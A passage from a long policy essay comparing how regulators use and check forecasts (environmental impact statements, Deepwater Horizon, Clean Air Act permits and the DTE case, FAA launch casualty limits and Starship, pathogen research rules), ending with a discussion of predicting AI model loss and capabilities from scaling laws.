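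Monitoring in California mostly checks whether developers keep their promises. A city can confirm that trucks take a new route away from a school without measuring the air there, so it may not learn whether its air quality forecast was right. California's environmental review law has also let opponents delay projects with environmental benefits, such as apartments close to public transport. In June 2025 the state exempted many urban housing projects from the law.

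### How often the forecasts come true

Agencies had written more than 10,000 impact statements by 1980, but almost nobody had gone back to check them. The political scientists Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher did so in *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987). They chose 29 statements from a random sample of 150 filed between 1974 and 1978, covering projects such as dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing. They found 1,105 forecasts and compared 239 of them with what happened, using agency records and about 120 interviews. Their ratings fall into five groups:

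| Result | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or basically accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Consistent with the outcome because the forecast was vague | 64 | 27% |
| Obvious, not yet due, or no effect predicted and none clearly seen | 21 | 9% |
| Partly wrong, disputed or unclear | 65 | 27% |
| Contradicted by events, or a harm missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

Few of the forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly right. Some were so vague that they were almost certain to hold. In St. Paul, Minnesota, for example, officials predicted that the schools had room for children from a new apartment complex. Enrollment at the local school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have held even if the number of students had doubled. It was sensible to tell the public this, but the forecast was useless for judging anyone's skill at forecasting.

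One of the definite forecasts that failed concerned a housing development next to a firing range in Virginia. Officials had ruled out bullets overshooting the range, but in April 1983 military police fired a few dozen stray bullets into the development, hitting several houses and yards.

Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts contained numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability. Promises of mitigation were the most accurate, because agencies generally kept them. Forecasts about controversial effects were the least accurate, although people presumably most wanted to rely on those.

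A British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), had similar results. It covers 865 predictions for 28 projects. The auditors could not check 377 of them (44%), mainly because the data were missing, the wording was vague or the timing was wrong. They judged 79% of the other 488 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 44% of all the predictions. They found only six effects that nobody had predicted.

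Audits of harder problems have been less encouraging. R. C. Buckley's 1991 review of 181 Australian statements found their predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments?*, which took the figure from another author's summary. Maest and Kuipers, in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, studied 25 US mines and found that mining had pushed pollution in streams or groundwater above the limits at 76% of them. Mitigation had failed at 64%, and most of the forecasts had overestimated how much it would help. The researchers chose the mines partly for the availability of data, so the sample was not random, and an environmental group that campaigns on mining supported the work. The results are still hard to dismiss, because water pollution was among the main reasons for these reviews.

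In *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*, Lintott, Richardson and colleagues (2016) compared risk ratings made before construction at 29 British wind farms with the number of bats the turbines later killed. The rank correlation between the two was 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The researchers judged the mitigation ineffective and called for more attention to what happens after construction.

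Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. One published forecast, which was not part of an impact statement, assumed that wind farms in southern Spain would kill 0.8 Egyptian vultures a year, but the average from 2009 to 2022 was 0.5, according to *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?*.

The broad audits probably show higher accuracy than the specialized ones because they include many easy forecasts, such as that a highway will displace the people whose homes are in its path. Even the specialized audits cover only projects that went ahead, so they miss any project stopped by a false alarm.

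### Writing forecasts that can fail

A forecast can be checked if it gives a quantity, a place, a date and a probability, and if someone is responsible for taking the measurement. A mining company could replace a forecast of no significant effect on groundwater with a forecast that sulfate in a particular well has a 90% chance of staying below 250 milligrams per liter for five years, and promise to publish monthly readings. Neighbors could then compare the readings with the forecast while there was still time to act.

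Applicants have little reason to make precise forecasts. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, observes that practitioners tend to avoid expressing uncertainty, partly to appear confident and avoid challenge. An AI developer would have the same incentive to tell a regulator only that it expected no significant risk. The regulator would therefore have to require precise forecasts and tolerate some errors made in good faith. If it punished every error, applicants would return to vague forecasts or exaggerate the risk to protect themselves.

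### Deepwater Horizon

Even a good record on ordinary forecasts is weak evidence that forecasts of rare disasters are accurate. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. Oil escaped for 87 days, and a federal court later found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf.

In 2007, the Minerals Management Service, the agency then in charge of offshore drilling, reviewed the environmental risks of leasing the area where the Deepwater Horizon spill later occurred. According to the Washington Post in May 2010, the agency put the most likely large spill at 4,600 barrels in one review and expected the oil to mostly disperse within ten days, probably without reaching land. In another, it estimated that a large spill from a platform would not exceed 1,500 barrels. The 2010 spill was almost 700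 times the larger figure, and oil reached more than 1,000 miles of coast.

The agency never prepared an EIS, or even an environmental assessment, for the well itself. In April 2009 it approved BP's exploration plan under a categorical exclusion. Congress had given it only 30 days to decide on such plans, which left little time for a study. BP called a spill unlikely and claimed that it could respond to the worst case, which it estimated at 162,000 barrels a day. That was more than twice the rate at which the well later released oil, but nobody made BP prove that it could handle a spill of that size.

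The estimate of 4,600 barrels may have been a fair guess at the most likely large spill, judging by earlier spills in US waters. But officials could not learn from it how bad an unlikely spill could be. Ixtoc I, a Mexican well in the same gulf, had already released about 3 million barrels in 1979 and 1980.

The government dropped its requirement for worst-case analysis in 1986, and the Supreme Court later accepted the change in *Robertson*, partly because the old rule overemphasized highly speculative harms. The replacement rule still required agencies to analyze unlikely catastrophes if credible science supported the analysis. A deepwater blowout should have qualified, but the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded in January 2011 that the Minerals Management Service had done no meaningful NEPA review of the potential consequences of drilling the well. The leasing reviews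 covered too large an area to examine one well closely, and the agency relied on them when it approved the well.

Officials temporarily halted deepwater drilling and announced in August 2010 that they would restrict the use of categorical exclusions for it. They began requiring companies to calculate each well's worst-case discharge and show that they had equipment to contain a blowout. The government also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had been responsible for promoting drilling, collecting revenue from it and policing its safety.

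The containment rule was probably the most useful change. With a better forecast, BP would have known that a blowout could be enormous, but it would still have needed a device to close the well, and engineers spent much of those 87 days developing one.

### Why so few people check

NEPA itself does not require anyone to compare a forecast with the outcome. Lawsuits focus on what the agency knew when it made its decision, so an agency has strong reasons to spend money on the study and few to spend it on monitoring. A company that monitors may collect evidence against itself. Some effects take a decade to appear, by which time the people who predicted them have often left.

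Outsiders who want to check the forecasts have trouble finding the data. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, found no single repository for NEPA documents, and some states kept water records only as disorganized paper files. Culhane's team could get adequate numerical data for only 53% of the effects it examined.

Some reformers would make approval depend on monitoring. In a 2002 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued that NEPA requires too much prediction and too little observation afterward. He proposed that agencies monitor a project's effects and commit beforehand to extra mitigation if those effects exceed the forecast. A White House task force recommended something similar in 2003. Canada took a step in this direction with its 1992 assessment law. Follow-up programs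 under that law are designed to check both the forecasts and the mitigation, according to *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*.

The federal government has tried this approach at Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona. Since the 1990s, scientists have monitored fish and sandbars downstream, and the dam's operators have adjusted the flow in response. This works because the operators can change the flow at any time. It would work less well for a mine that had already contaminated an aquifer. Developers and their lenders also dislike open-ended conditions, for the same reason that reactor owners wanted protection from new requirements. A condition that specified the trigger and the response in advance would give them more certainty, but the agency could write one only if its forecast were precise enough to set the trigger.

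### Less review since 2025

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed environmental review in a case about a planned 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Opponents wanted the Surface Transportation Board to study the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part agreed that the board did not have to (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025, *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*). The drilling and refining were separate in time and place from the railroad. The lower court had also not given the board the substantial deference NEPA requires (ELR, 2025, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*).

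The majority called its ruling a "course correction" and described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", according to Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025). Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court that finds a study inadequate and sends it back does not always have to cancel the approval in the meantime. This could matter a great deal, because the threat of losing an approval was one of agencies' main reasons to do the study properly. According to the law firm Fredrikson, Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought it followed from the Court's existing precedents.

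The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had withdrawn the government-wide regulations a few weeks earlier, effective April 11, 2025. *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to an executive order and a 2024 appeals court opinion, and reports that a district court also ruled that the council had never had the power to issue binding regulations. Each agency now writes its own procedures with guidance from the council, so the rules on early construction and on keeping promises of mitigation depend more on which agency is in charge.

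On July 7, 2026, alongside its reactor licensing reforms, the NRC proposed to rewrite its own environmental review procedures. It would generally study only radiation and security, the subjects it has the power to regulate. Its reviews would mostly stop covering dust, noise and damage to wildlife during construction, although other environmental laws would still apply. The NRC would also create new categorical exclusions, including some for construction permits, and let companies propose more.

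Under the proposed rule, an applicant could hire a contractor to draft the environmental study under NRC supervision if the contractor had no financial stake in the outcome. The NRC would remain responsible for the conclusions. It would have one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years for an EIS. An EIS would be limited to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex actions, not counting citations and appendices. The NRC would no longer have to circulate a draft EIS for comment, though it would invite comments when it announced the study. Kriha and colleagues expect lawsuits if the NRC adopts the rule in this form.

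### Are shorter reviews better?

The Council on Environmental Quality found that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. Delay also affects projects that would help the environment, such as power lines for wind and solar farms. Many projects have also waited years for courts to uphold their reviews. The Breakthrough Institute, which favors faster permitting, reported in 2024 that agencies had won about 80% of the NEPA cases that reached the appeals courts over the previous decade, after an average of roughly four years.

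Defenders of NEPA reply that lawsuits are rare and that the law is blamed for delays it didn't cause. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that opponents sued over about one in 450 reviews. In a later study of Forest Service decisions, Ruple and colleagues attributed many delays to small budgets, staff turnover and applicants who were slow to supply information, none of which a page limit would fix. But the count of lawsuits understates their influence, because an agency that fears being sued may add hundreds of pages to every study.

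The audits support shortening impact statements more than narrowing their scope. Most of the forecasts that Culhane's team found had no numbers, and an agency could drop many of them without losing anything checkable, then use some of the time saved to measure what happened. Deepwater Horizon shows the risk of narrowing the scope, because the agency used an exclusion there to skip the only review in which it could have examined the well closely.

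Dropping the draft statement also worries people who want outsiders to test an agency's forecasts. In the Methow Valley, the Forest Service's draft estimated modest harm to the deer, and a state agency that knew the herd replied that the loss could be more than three times as large. Under the NRC's proposal, outsiders could comment only at the start, before the NRC had made a forecast they could dispute.

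## How do air permits, rocket launch licenses and pathogen research rules treat a failed forecast?

Under NEPA, an agency can predict serious harm and approve the project anyway. In three other US programs, a forecast has direct legal consequences. A power plant's owner needs a permit for a renovation that it expects to raise pollution by more than a set amount. A company can launch a rocket only if it calculates that the expected number of casualties is below a limit. A scientist who wants federal money for an experiment faces extra review if officials expect it to produce a more dangerous pathogen.

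### A permit that depends on the owner's own forecast

New Source Review, a Clean Air Act program that Congress created in 1977, requires companies to get a permit before they build a large new source of air pollution. Plants that already existed need a permit only if a modification would significantly increase their emissions. Getting one usually means installing the best available pollution controls, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars at an old coal plant, so the owner has a strong reason to forecast a small increase.

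The owner makes the forecast itself. Under the federal rule, which appears in the eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the owner of an existing power plant has to:

1. Calculate baseline emissions, the yearly average over any 24 consecutive months in the previous five years.
2. Forecast the highest yearly emissions in the five years after the work, or ten years if the work adds enough capacity.
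3. Subtract any emissions that the old plant could have produced anyway and that have nothing to do with the project, such as those from growing demand for electricity.
4. Compare the increase with a threshold, which is 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides and 0.6 tons for lead.

Suppose a coal unit emitted 9,000 tons of sulfur dioxide one year and 11,000 the next, for a baseline of 10,000. The owner wants to replace worn boiler tubes and expects emissions to peak at 10,300 tons in the third year afterward. It attributes 270 tons of that to demand that the old tubes could have met:

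10,300 − 270 − 10,000 = 30 tons

The increase is below 40 tons, so the owner doesn't need a permit. If the owner could attribute only 250 tons to demand, the increase would be 50 tons, and the owner would need a permit unless cuts elsewhere at the plant offset enough of the increase. The two estimates differ by 20 tons, or 0.2% of the unit's emissions. Nobody can forecast a coal plant's emissions that precisely several years ahead, so in a close case the result depends heavily on the owner's assumptions.

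The rule partly makes up for this by requiring some owners to check their forecasts. If the forecast increase is at least half the threshold, the owner has to record its calculation before starting work and measure emissions for five or ten years afterward. Owners of power plants have to send the calculation to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and report their emissions every year. If the project causes a significant increase, it counts as a major modification regardless of the forecast. The owner has then built without a required permit and may have to pay penalties and install the controls.

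This system has a large gap, because the owners who rely most on the demand exclusion can face the least follow-up. If the owner in the example attributed 295 tons to demand, its forecast increase would be only 5 tons. It would still have to keep a record of the calculation, but this rule would no longer require it to monitor or report its emissions. The gap matters less for large coal plants, which generally have to measure their emissions continuously under other rules.

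### DTE Energy and the 7,797 tons

In March 2010 DTE Energy began renovating a unit at Monroe, the largest coal plant in Michigan. According to Justia's *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013), the work took 83 days and cost $65 million. DTE forecast that yearly emissions would rise by 3,701 tons of sulfur dioxide and 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides, each roughly 100 times the threshold. It then attributed all 7,797 tons to demand, which brought the forecast increase to zero. It sent this calculation to the state the day before work started and did not apply for a permit.

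The EPA sued that August. DTE argued that the case was premature because emissions had not risen, and the trial court agreed. According to Cetient's *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, the only question in the 2013 appeal was whether the EPA could challenge a forecast before there were results to prove or disprove it. Two of the three judges on the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit said it could, but only if the owner had made no forecast or had broken the rules for making one. The EPA could not "second-guess" a forecast that followed the rules. Schoonover (2015), in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, argued that the ruling left the EPA only narrow procedural grounds and weakened review before construction.

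The trial court ruled for DTE again, and the case returned to the same three Sixth Circuit judges, who each wrote a separate opinion in *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017). Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey thought DTE had given the EPA nothing to evaluate, because it never explained why demand would account for the whole increase. The unit already ran whenever it could but was out of service almost 20% of the time. The renovation would let it run at least 12 more days a year, so at least some of the extra pollution would come from the project. An EPA expert had run DTE's own computer model with and without the renovation, keeping everything else the same, and concluded that the renovated unit would produce more electricity because it would break down less.

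Judge John Rogers, who had been in the 2013 majority, dissented. In his view, the EPA was disputing DTE's interpretation of its data, and no regulation told owners which method to use. DTE had explained that it expected more demand on this unit in 2013 because another unit at the plant would be shut for maintenance that year. Rogers warned that if owners had to defend such judgments in court before building, they would in effect need the EPA's approval for every forecast. Judge Alice Batchelder had made the same objection in 2013 and still held it, but she considered herself bound by the earlier ruling and cast the deciding vote to send the case back for trial.

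By then everyone knew that emissions had not risen. The Sixth Circuit held that this did not matter, because an owner has to follow the rules for forecasts before it builds. An owner can start work without waiting for the EPA's opinion, but at its own risk.

The outcome does not vindicate either side's forecast. DTE correctly predicted that emissions would not increase, but its explanation was wrong, because demand fell after the renovation. The EPA predicted an increase that did not happen. But soon after the EPA sued, a court ordered DTE not to use the unit more than before the renovation, so nobody knows how much the unit would have emitted without the lawsuit.

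Daughtrey's position is the better one for a system that relies on forecasts, though it may seem unfair to punish a company for a forecast that came true. If good results excused a bad calculation, owners could write down whatever number avoided a permit and hope for low demand. Waiting for results can also delay pollution controls. DTE put off installing new ones on the unit for about four years, according to environmentalists and the EPA. In 2020 DTE settled the case by agreeing to pay a $1.8 million penalty and cut pollution at five coal plants.

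### Same rule, different enforcement

The EPA has changed its position on these forecasts three times since 2017 without changing the rule for making them. Scott Pruitt, then the EPA's administrator, told the agency's regional offices in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (2017) that an owner meets its obligations if it follows the rules for calculating, recording and monitoring. The memo also let owners factor into their forecasts their intention to hold emissions down after a project. According to Utility Dive, the EPA would no longer "second guess" companies' estimates. The Supreme Court declined to hear DTE's case four days after the memo.

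*New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (Regan, 2022) rescinded the policy under President Biden, and *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test* (Zeldin, 2025) reinstated it on September 15, 2025. An owner's forecast that is safe from challenge under one administration may therefore become the basis for a lawsuit under the next. An increase in emissions after the work is a violation under either policy.

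In July 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another EPA rule that gives owners more leeway. Since 2020, when owners first work out whether a project needs a permit, they have been able to count its expected cuts in pollution as well as its increases. FindLaw's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* includes an example of how an owner could abuse this. One change at a plant adds 30 tons of emissions, another adds 60, and a third removes 25. If the owner treats the last two as a single project that adds 35 tons, both projects fall below the 40-ton threshold, even though total emissions rise by 65 tons.

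The court thought existing definitions and the threat of penalties were enough to deter this. It also allowed owners to count emissions cuts that come after the increase, but did not decide whether a long gap between the two would be illegal. At the Cumberland coal plant in Tennessee, for example, the Tennessee Valley Authority has been building gas turbines without this permit by relying on the later closure of other units. Until those units close, the old and new equipment can run at the same time.

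The EPA may also let companies start building sooner. A proposal described in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026) would let them build non-polluting parts before they have a permit. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* sets out the change for both new plants and major modifications. According to *Good News on New Source Review*, by the consulting firm ALL4, a final version is on the agency's 2026 agenda. Like the NRC's proposal to narrow the definition of reactor construction, the change would let companies spend more before a regulator rules on their application.

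### One casualty in 10,000 launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. Unlike the owner of a coal plant, a launch company needs the government's approval even if its forecast is favorable. Under Part 450, a set of rules the FAA adopted in 2020, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public must not exceed one per 10,000 launches. In any single launch, nobody outside the operation may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of being killed or seriously injured.

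For falling debris, the basic calculation is:

expected casualties = chance of failure × area endangered by debris × people per unit of area

Analysts do this for each way the rocket could fail and each place the debris could land, then add up the results. They also account for people sheltering in buildings, and for explosions and toxic gas.

Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of breaking up over a thinly populated coast with two people per square kilometer. The pieces would endanger anyone within a combined area of 5,000 square meters, or 0.005 square kilometers:

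0.01 × 0.005 × 2 = 0.0001

This possible breakup alone uses up the whole limit. Over a city with 2,000 people per square kilometer, the same breakup would exceed the limit a thousandfold, so companies usually launch over the ocean.

The population and the size of the debris are fairly easy to estimate, but a new rocket's chance of failure is much harder. Under Part 450, a company whose rocket has flown fewer than twice must base its estimate on the record of earlier rockets built in similar circumstances. After two flights, it must account for the rocket's own record, so each failure should make the next forecast more pessimistic.

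The FAA also requires companies to consider what would happen if the rocket failed. If a foreseeable failure in some part of the flight would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, the company generally needs a way to end the flight safely, such as explosives that break up the rocket before it can reach a town. This requirement is valuable because it does not depend on an estimate of how likely the failure is, although a company with a very reliable rocket can ask for an exception.

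The safety record can rule out only very large errors in the risk estimates. The FAA had licensed about 1,000 launches and reentries by August 2025, and none had killed or seriously injured a member of the public. If each had carried exactly the maximum permitted risk, the expected total would be 0.1 casualties, and the chance of no casualties would have been about 90%. Even at ten times that risk, the chance would have been 37%.

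### Starship in 2023

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, has tested the launch licensing system more than any other rocket. The FAA licensed Starship's first full flight on April 14, 2023, and SpaceX launched the rocket from the Texas coast six days later. Several engines failed, and the rocket began to tumble about 24 miles up. Nobody had expected a perfect flight, and the license did not depend on success.

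But some of the safety forecasts were wrong too. The engines destroyed the concrete under the launch mount and threw large chunks of it thousands of feet. The US Fish and Wildlife Service reported that pulverized concrete fell up to 6.5 miles away and a fire burned 3.5 acres of a state park. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the company had wrongly concluded from an earlier engine test that the concrete would survive one launch. He also said the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after its self-destruct explosives went off. The delay was probably the more serious mistake, because the forecast of where debris would fall depends on ending the flight promptly.

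The FAA required an investigation, which SpaceX carried out under the agency's supervision. In September 2023 the FAA accepted the report, which listed 63 corrective actions, including changes to the launch pad and more testing of the system that destroys the rocket. SpaceX could not fly again until it had made the changes that affected public safety and the FAA had modified its license. The second flight was on November 18, seven months after the first.

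A company can also tell the FAA in advance which failures it expects in a test. Before Starship's fourth flight, in June 2024, the FAA agreed that SpaceX would not have to investigate if it lost the ship in any of three specified ways during its return to Earth, after checking that none would endanger the public. Any other serious failure would still have required an investigation. The list lets the regulator distinguish failures it has already considered from unexpected ones.

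### Starship in early 2025

On January 16, 2025, Starship's upper stage broke up during its seventh flight and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA received one report of minor damage to a car. It had closed some airspace beforehand but closed a much larger area only after the breakup. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that three aircraft carrying about 450 people had flown through the closed area after their crews declared fuel emergencies.

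SpaceX concluded that vibrations several times stronger than those in its tests had probably caused propellant leaks and a fire. The FAA approved the next flight on February 28, before the investigation was finished. Its rules allow this if the agency finds that flying again would not endanger the public. On March 6 the upper stage failed again, at a similar point in the flight but from a different cause. According to the FAA, the debris disrupted about 240 airline flights.

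No one was hurt in either accident, so neither shows that the casualty forecast was wrong. But the FAA had looked mainly at whether SpaceX could fly without injuring people, and the casualty limit does not cover the disruption from clearing aircraft out of the airspace over several countries. For the ninth flight, in May, the agency lengthened the closed area from 885 to about 1,600 nautical miles and required SpaceX to launch outside the busiest hours for air travel. SpaceX lost that ship too, but the FAA said all the debris fell inside the designated areas.

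The FAA's response was reasonable overall. The agency could change the conditions for the next flight within weeks and keep more people out of the way, though it could not make a new rocket reliable. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to reconsider Part 450 and amend or rescind parts of it to speed up licensing. Shorter reviews could give the FAA less time to question a company's failure estimates, even if the casualty limit stays the same.

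### What officials "reasonably anticipate" about a pathogen

Rules for pathogen research have no equivalent of the FAA's formula. In 2011, two laboratories alarmed many scientists by making a deadly bird flu virus spread between mammals. The US government paused funding for some such work in October 2014 while it considered new rules. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review for research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen made more transmissible or more harmful.

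Staff at the funding agency, usually part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first looked for proposals that might qualify and referred them to an HHS committee with experts in fields such as biosafety, security, ethics and law. The committee considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The funding agency then made the final decision and could attach conditions. The policy generally did not cover work to develop vaccines or track natural outbreaks.

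Only three projects had gone through the HHS review when the Government Accountability Office examined it in January 2023. Two were long-running influenza studies that the government had paused in 2014. The small number could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or that NIH staff rarely expected a dangerous result. The office could not tell which, partly because HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". The office recommended a clearer standard.

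A dispute in October 2022 showed how much can depend on the choice of comparison. Boston University researchers had combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The combined virus killed 80% of infected mice, compared with 100% for the original strain and none for the newer one. An NIH official said the agency should have heard about the work in advance. The university replied that its own safety committee and the city had approved the work, and that the combined virus was less dangerous than the original. But it was much more dangerous to mice than the newer strain, which supported the NIH official's position.

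In May 2024 the White House science office published a broader policy that finally defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome qualifies if experts in the field would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They do not have to be confident that it will happen, but a very unlikely outcome does not count. This is an improvement, although two experts could still agree that an outcome has a 3% chance and disagree about whether that is trivial. For a pathogen that could kill millions, a 3% chance would be very high by the FAA's standards.

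### The tenfold rule

In 2016, the EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, had a grant to study bat coronaviruses with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH staff asked whether some of the planned work on altered viruses fell under the 2014 funding pause. After hearing from EcoHealth, they decided that it did not, because they did not reasonably anticipate that the work would produce a more dangerous virus.

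NIH added a condition to the grant in case the forecast was wrong. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original, the researchers had to stop those experiments immediately and report the result. EcoHealth itself had suggested a tenfold limit. In principle this was a good arrangement, because NIH let the work begin on a forecast but chose in advance a measurement that would show the forecast was failing and specified what the researchers had to do then.

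The reporting requirement worked badly in practice. EcoHealth's progress report for the last year of the original grant was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. That October, NIH told Congress that mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the unaltered one, and that EcoHealth had broken the terms of its grant by not reporting this immediately. NIH added that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

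EcoHealth replied that it had reported the relevant data in April 2018 and that NIH had raised no concern. It also denied that the condition applied, because the researchers had measured the viruses' genetic material rather than counting live virus, and because the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment. EcoHealth blamed NIH's computer system for the late report, but NIH found no evidence of the problem.

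The number was precise, but NIH and EcoHealth had not settled how or when to measure growth. The condition was also based on how fast a virus grew, while officials cared most about how much harm it could do. Only the researchers whose work would have to stop could see the results. NIH later asked for the original laboratory records from Wuhan but did not get them.

In January 2023 the HHS inspector general criticized EcoHealth for the late report, but also found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively or followed up promptly on the missing report. HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025. The experiments had taken place more than five years before the bar, so the penalty could not have limited their danger, though it may deter other researchers.

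### The 2025 pause

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. The order ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused funding for it in the United States until a new policy was ready. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

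The 2024 policy took effect the next day, so for a time researchers had to follow both. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. Meanwhile, NIH asked researchers to identify work that might be covered. In July 2025 *Science* reported that the agency had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

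HHS reviewed three projects in about five years, and NIH then suspended dozens in a few months. The science cannot have changed that much, so most of the difference must come from the wording of the order and who was interpreting it. Some of the suspensions were probably false alarms. The earlier system may also have missed projects that deserved a review, but outsiders cannot check because nobody kept a public list of the proposals that NIH staff considered and cleared.

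### Who finds out that the forecast was wrong?

The three programs give the forecast to different people and respond to errors in different ways:

| | Air permits | Launch licenses | Pathogen research before the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the forecast | Plant owner | Launch company, with FAA review | Agency staff, then expert reviewers |
| What triggers the rule | An increase of, for example, 40 tons a year | More than 0.0001 expected casualties | A "reasonably anticipated" dangerous result |
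| If the forecast is favorable | Owner can build without this permit | Company still needs a license | Project skips the special review |
| If events contradict it | Penalties and new pollution controls | Investigation and new license terms | Depends on the grant's conditions |

A numerical limit lets a company plan and gives a court something definite to enforce, but the company can also adjust its forecast to meet the limit. DTE's forecast came out at exactly zero after the company subtracted all the tons that would have counted against it. A launch company has a similar incentive to assume a low chance of failure, so it matters that the FAA reviews the calculation before the flight. Reviewers who use their judgment are harder to satisfy by adjusting the numbers, but their decisions are also harder to predict and harder for others to check.

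The penalties matter less than how quickly someone outside the project learns of the error. When Starship broke up, airline passengers filmed it and the FAA began closing airspace within minutes. Instruments in a power plant's chimney record its emissions, and the EPA can compare them with the owner's forecast a year later. Only the laboratory could see how fast the coronaviruses were growing, and NIH waited years for a full account. Likewise, only the AI developer would see most test results during a training run, unless its permit gave someone else access.

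## How well can an AI model's capabilities be predicted before training?

A launch company can forecast casualties because physics largely determines where debris lands. AI developers can forecast one quantity about as well, the pretraining loss of a large training run, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. They do this using a set of small, cheap runs. Loss is a much weaker guide to what a regulator would want to know, such as whether the model could break into a bank's network.

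### How developers forecast loss

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the developer calculates the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If the model gave three such tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, the logarithms give values of 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 0.73. The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.1, which means the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely options.

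In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly as developers use bigger models, more text and more computation. (Kaplan and McCandlish now hold senior posts at Anthropic.) Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version of the formula in 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people write. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

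1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes about 100 times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.81.

The five constants stay the same as N and D grow, so a developer can train a few dozen small models, solve for the constants, and then put in the size of the model it wants to build. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had closely forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

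The formula's constants hold only for one way of training, so a developer that changes its data or model design may have to fit them again. The constants are also hard to estimate precisely. When Besiroglu and colleagues reanalyzed Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got noticeably different values. And the formula is an observed pattern that nobody has fully explained, so it could fail at an untested scale.

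### From loss to ability

OpenAI also forecast how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The forecasts were mostly accurate, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, presumably because small models solved them too rarely to show a trend. A regulator would have the same difficulty forecasting dangerous skills, because the ones that matter most are those that smaller models lack.

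Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that performance on many tasks was near zero in smaller models and then rose suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method often caused the jump. If a task has 50 steps and a model must get every one right, a model with 90% accuracy per step succeeds 0.5% of the time and one with 99% accuracy succeeds 61% of the time, so gradual improvement per step can produce a sudden jump in the success rate.

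This helps a forecaster who can measure single steps, but it only partly reassures a regulator. An attacker has to complete the whole task, so the regulator needs to forecast the overall success rate, which is the one that jumps. That would require knowing in advance which steps the task involves and measuring small models on each.

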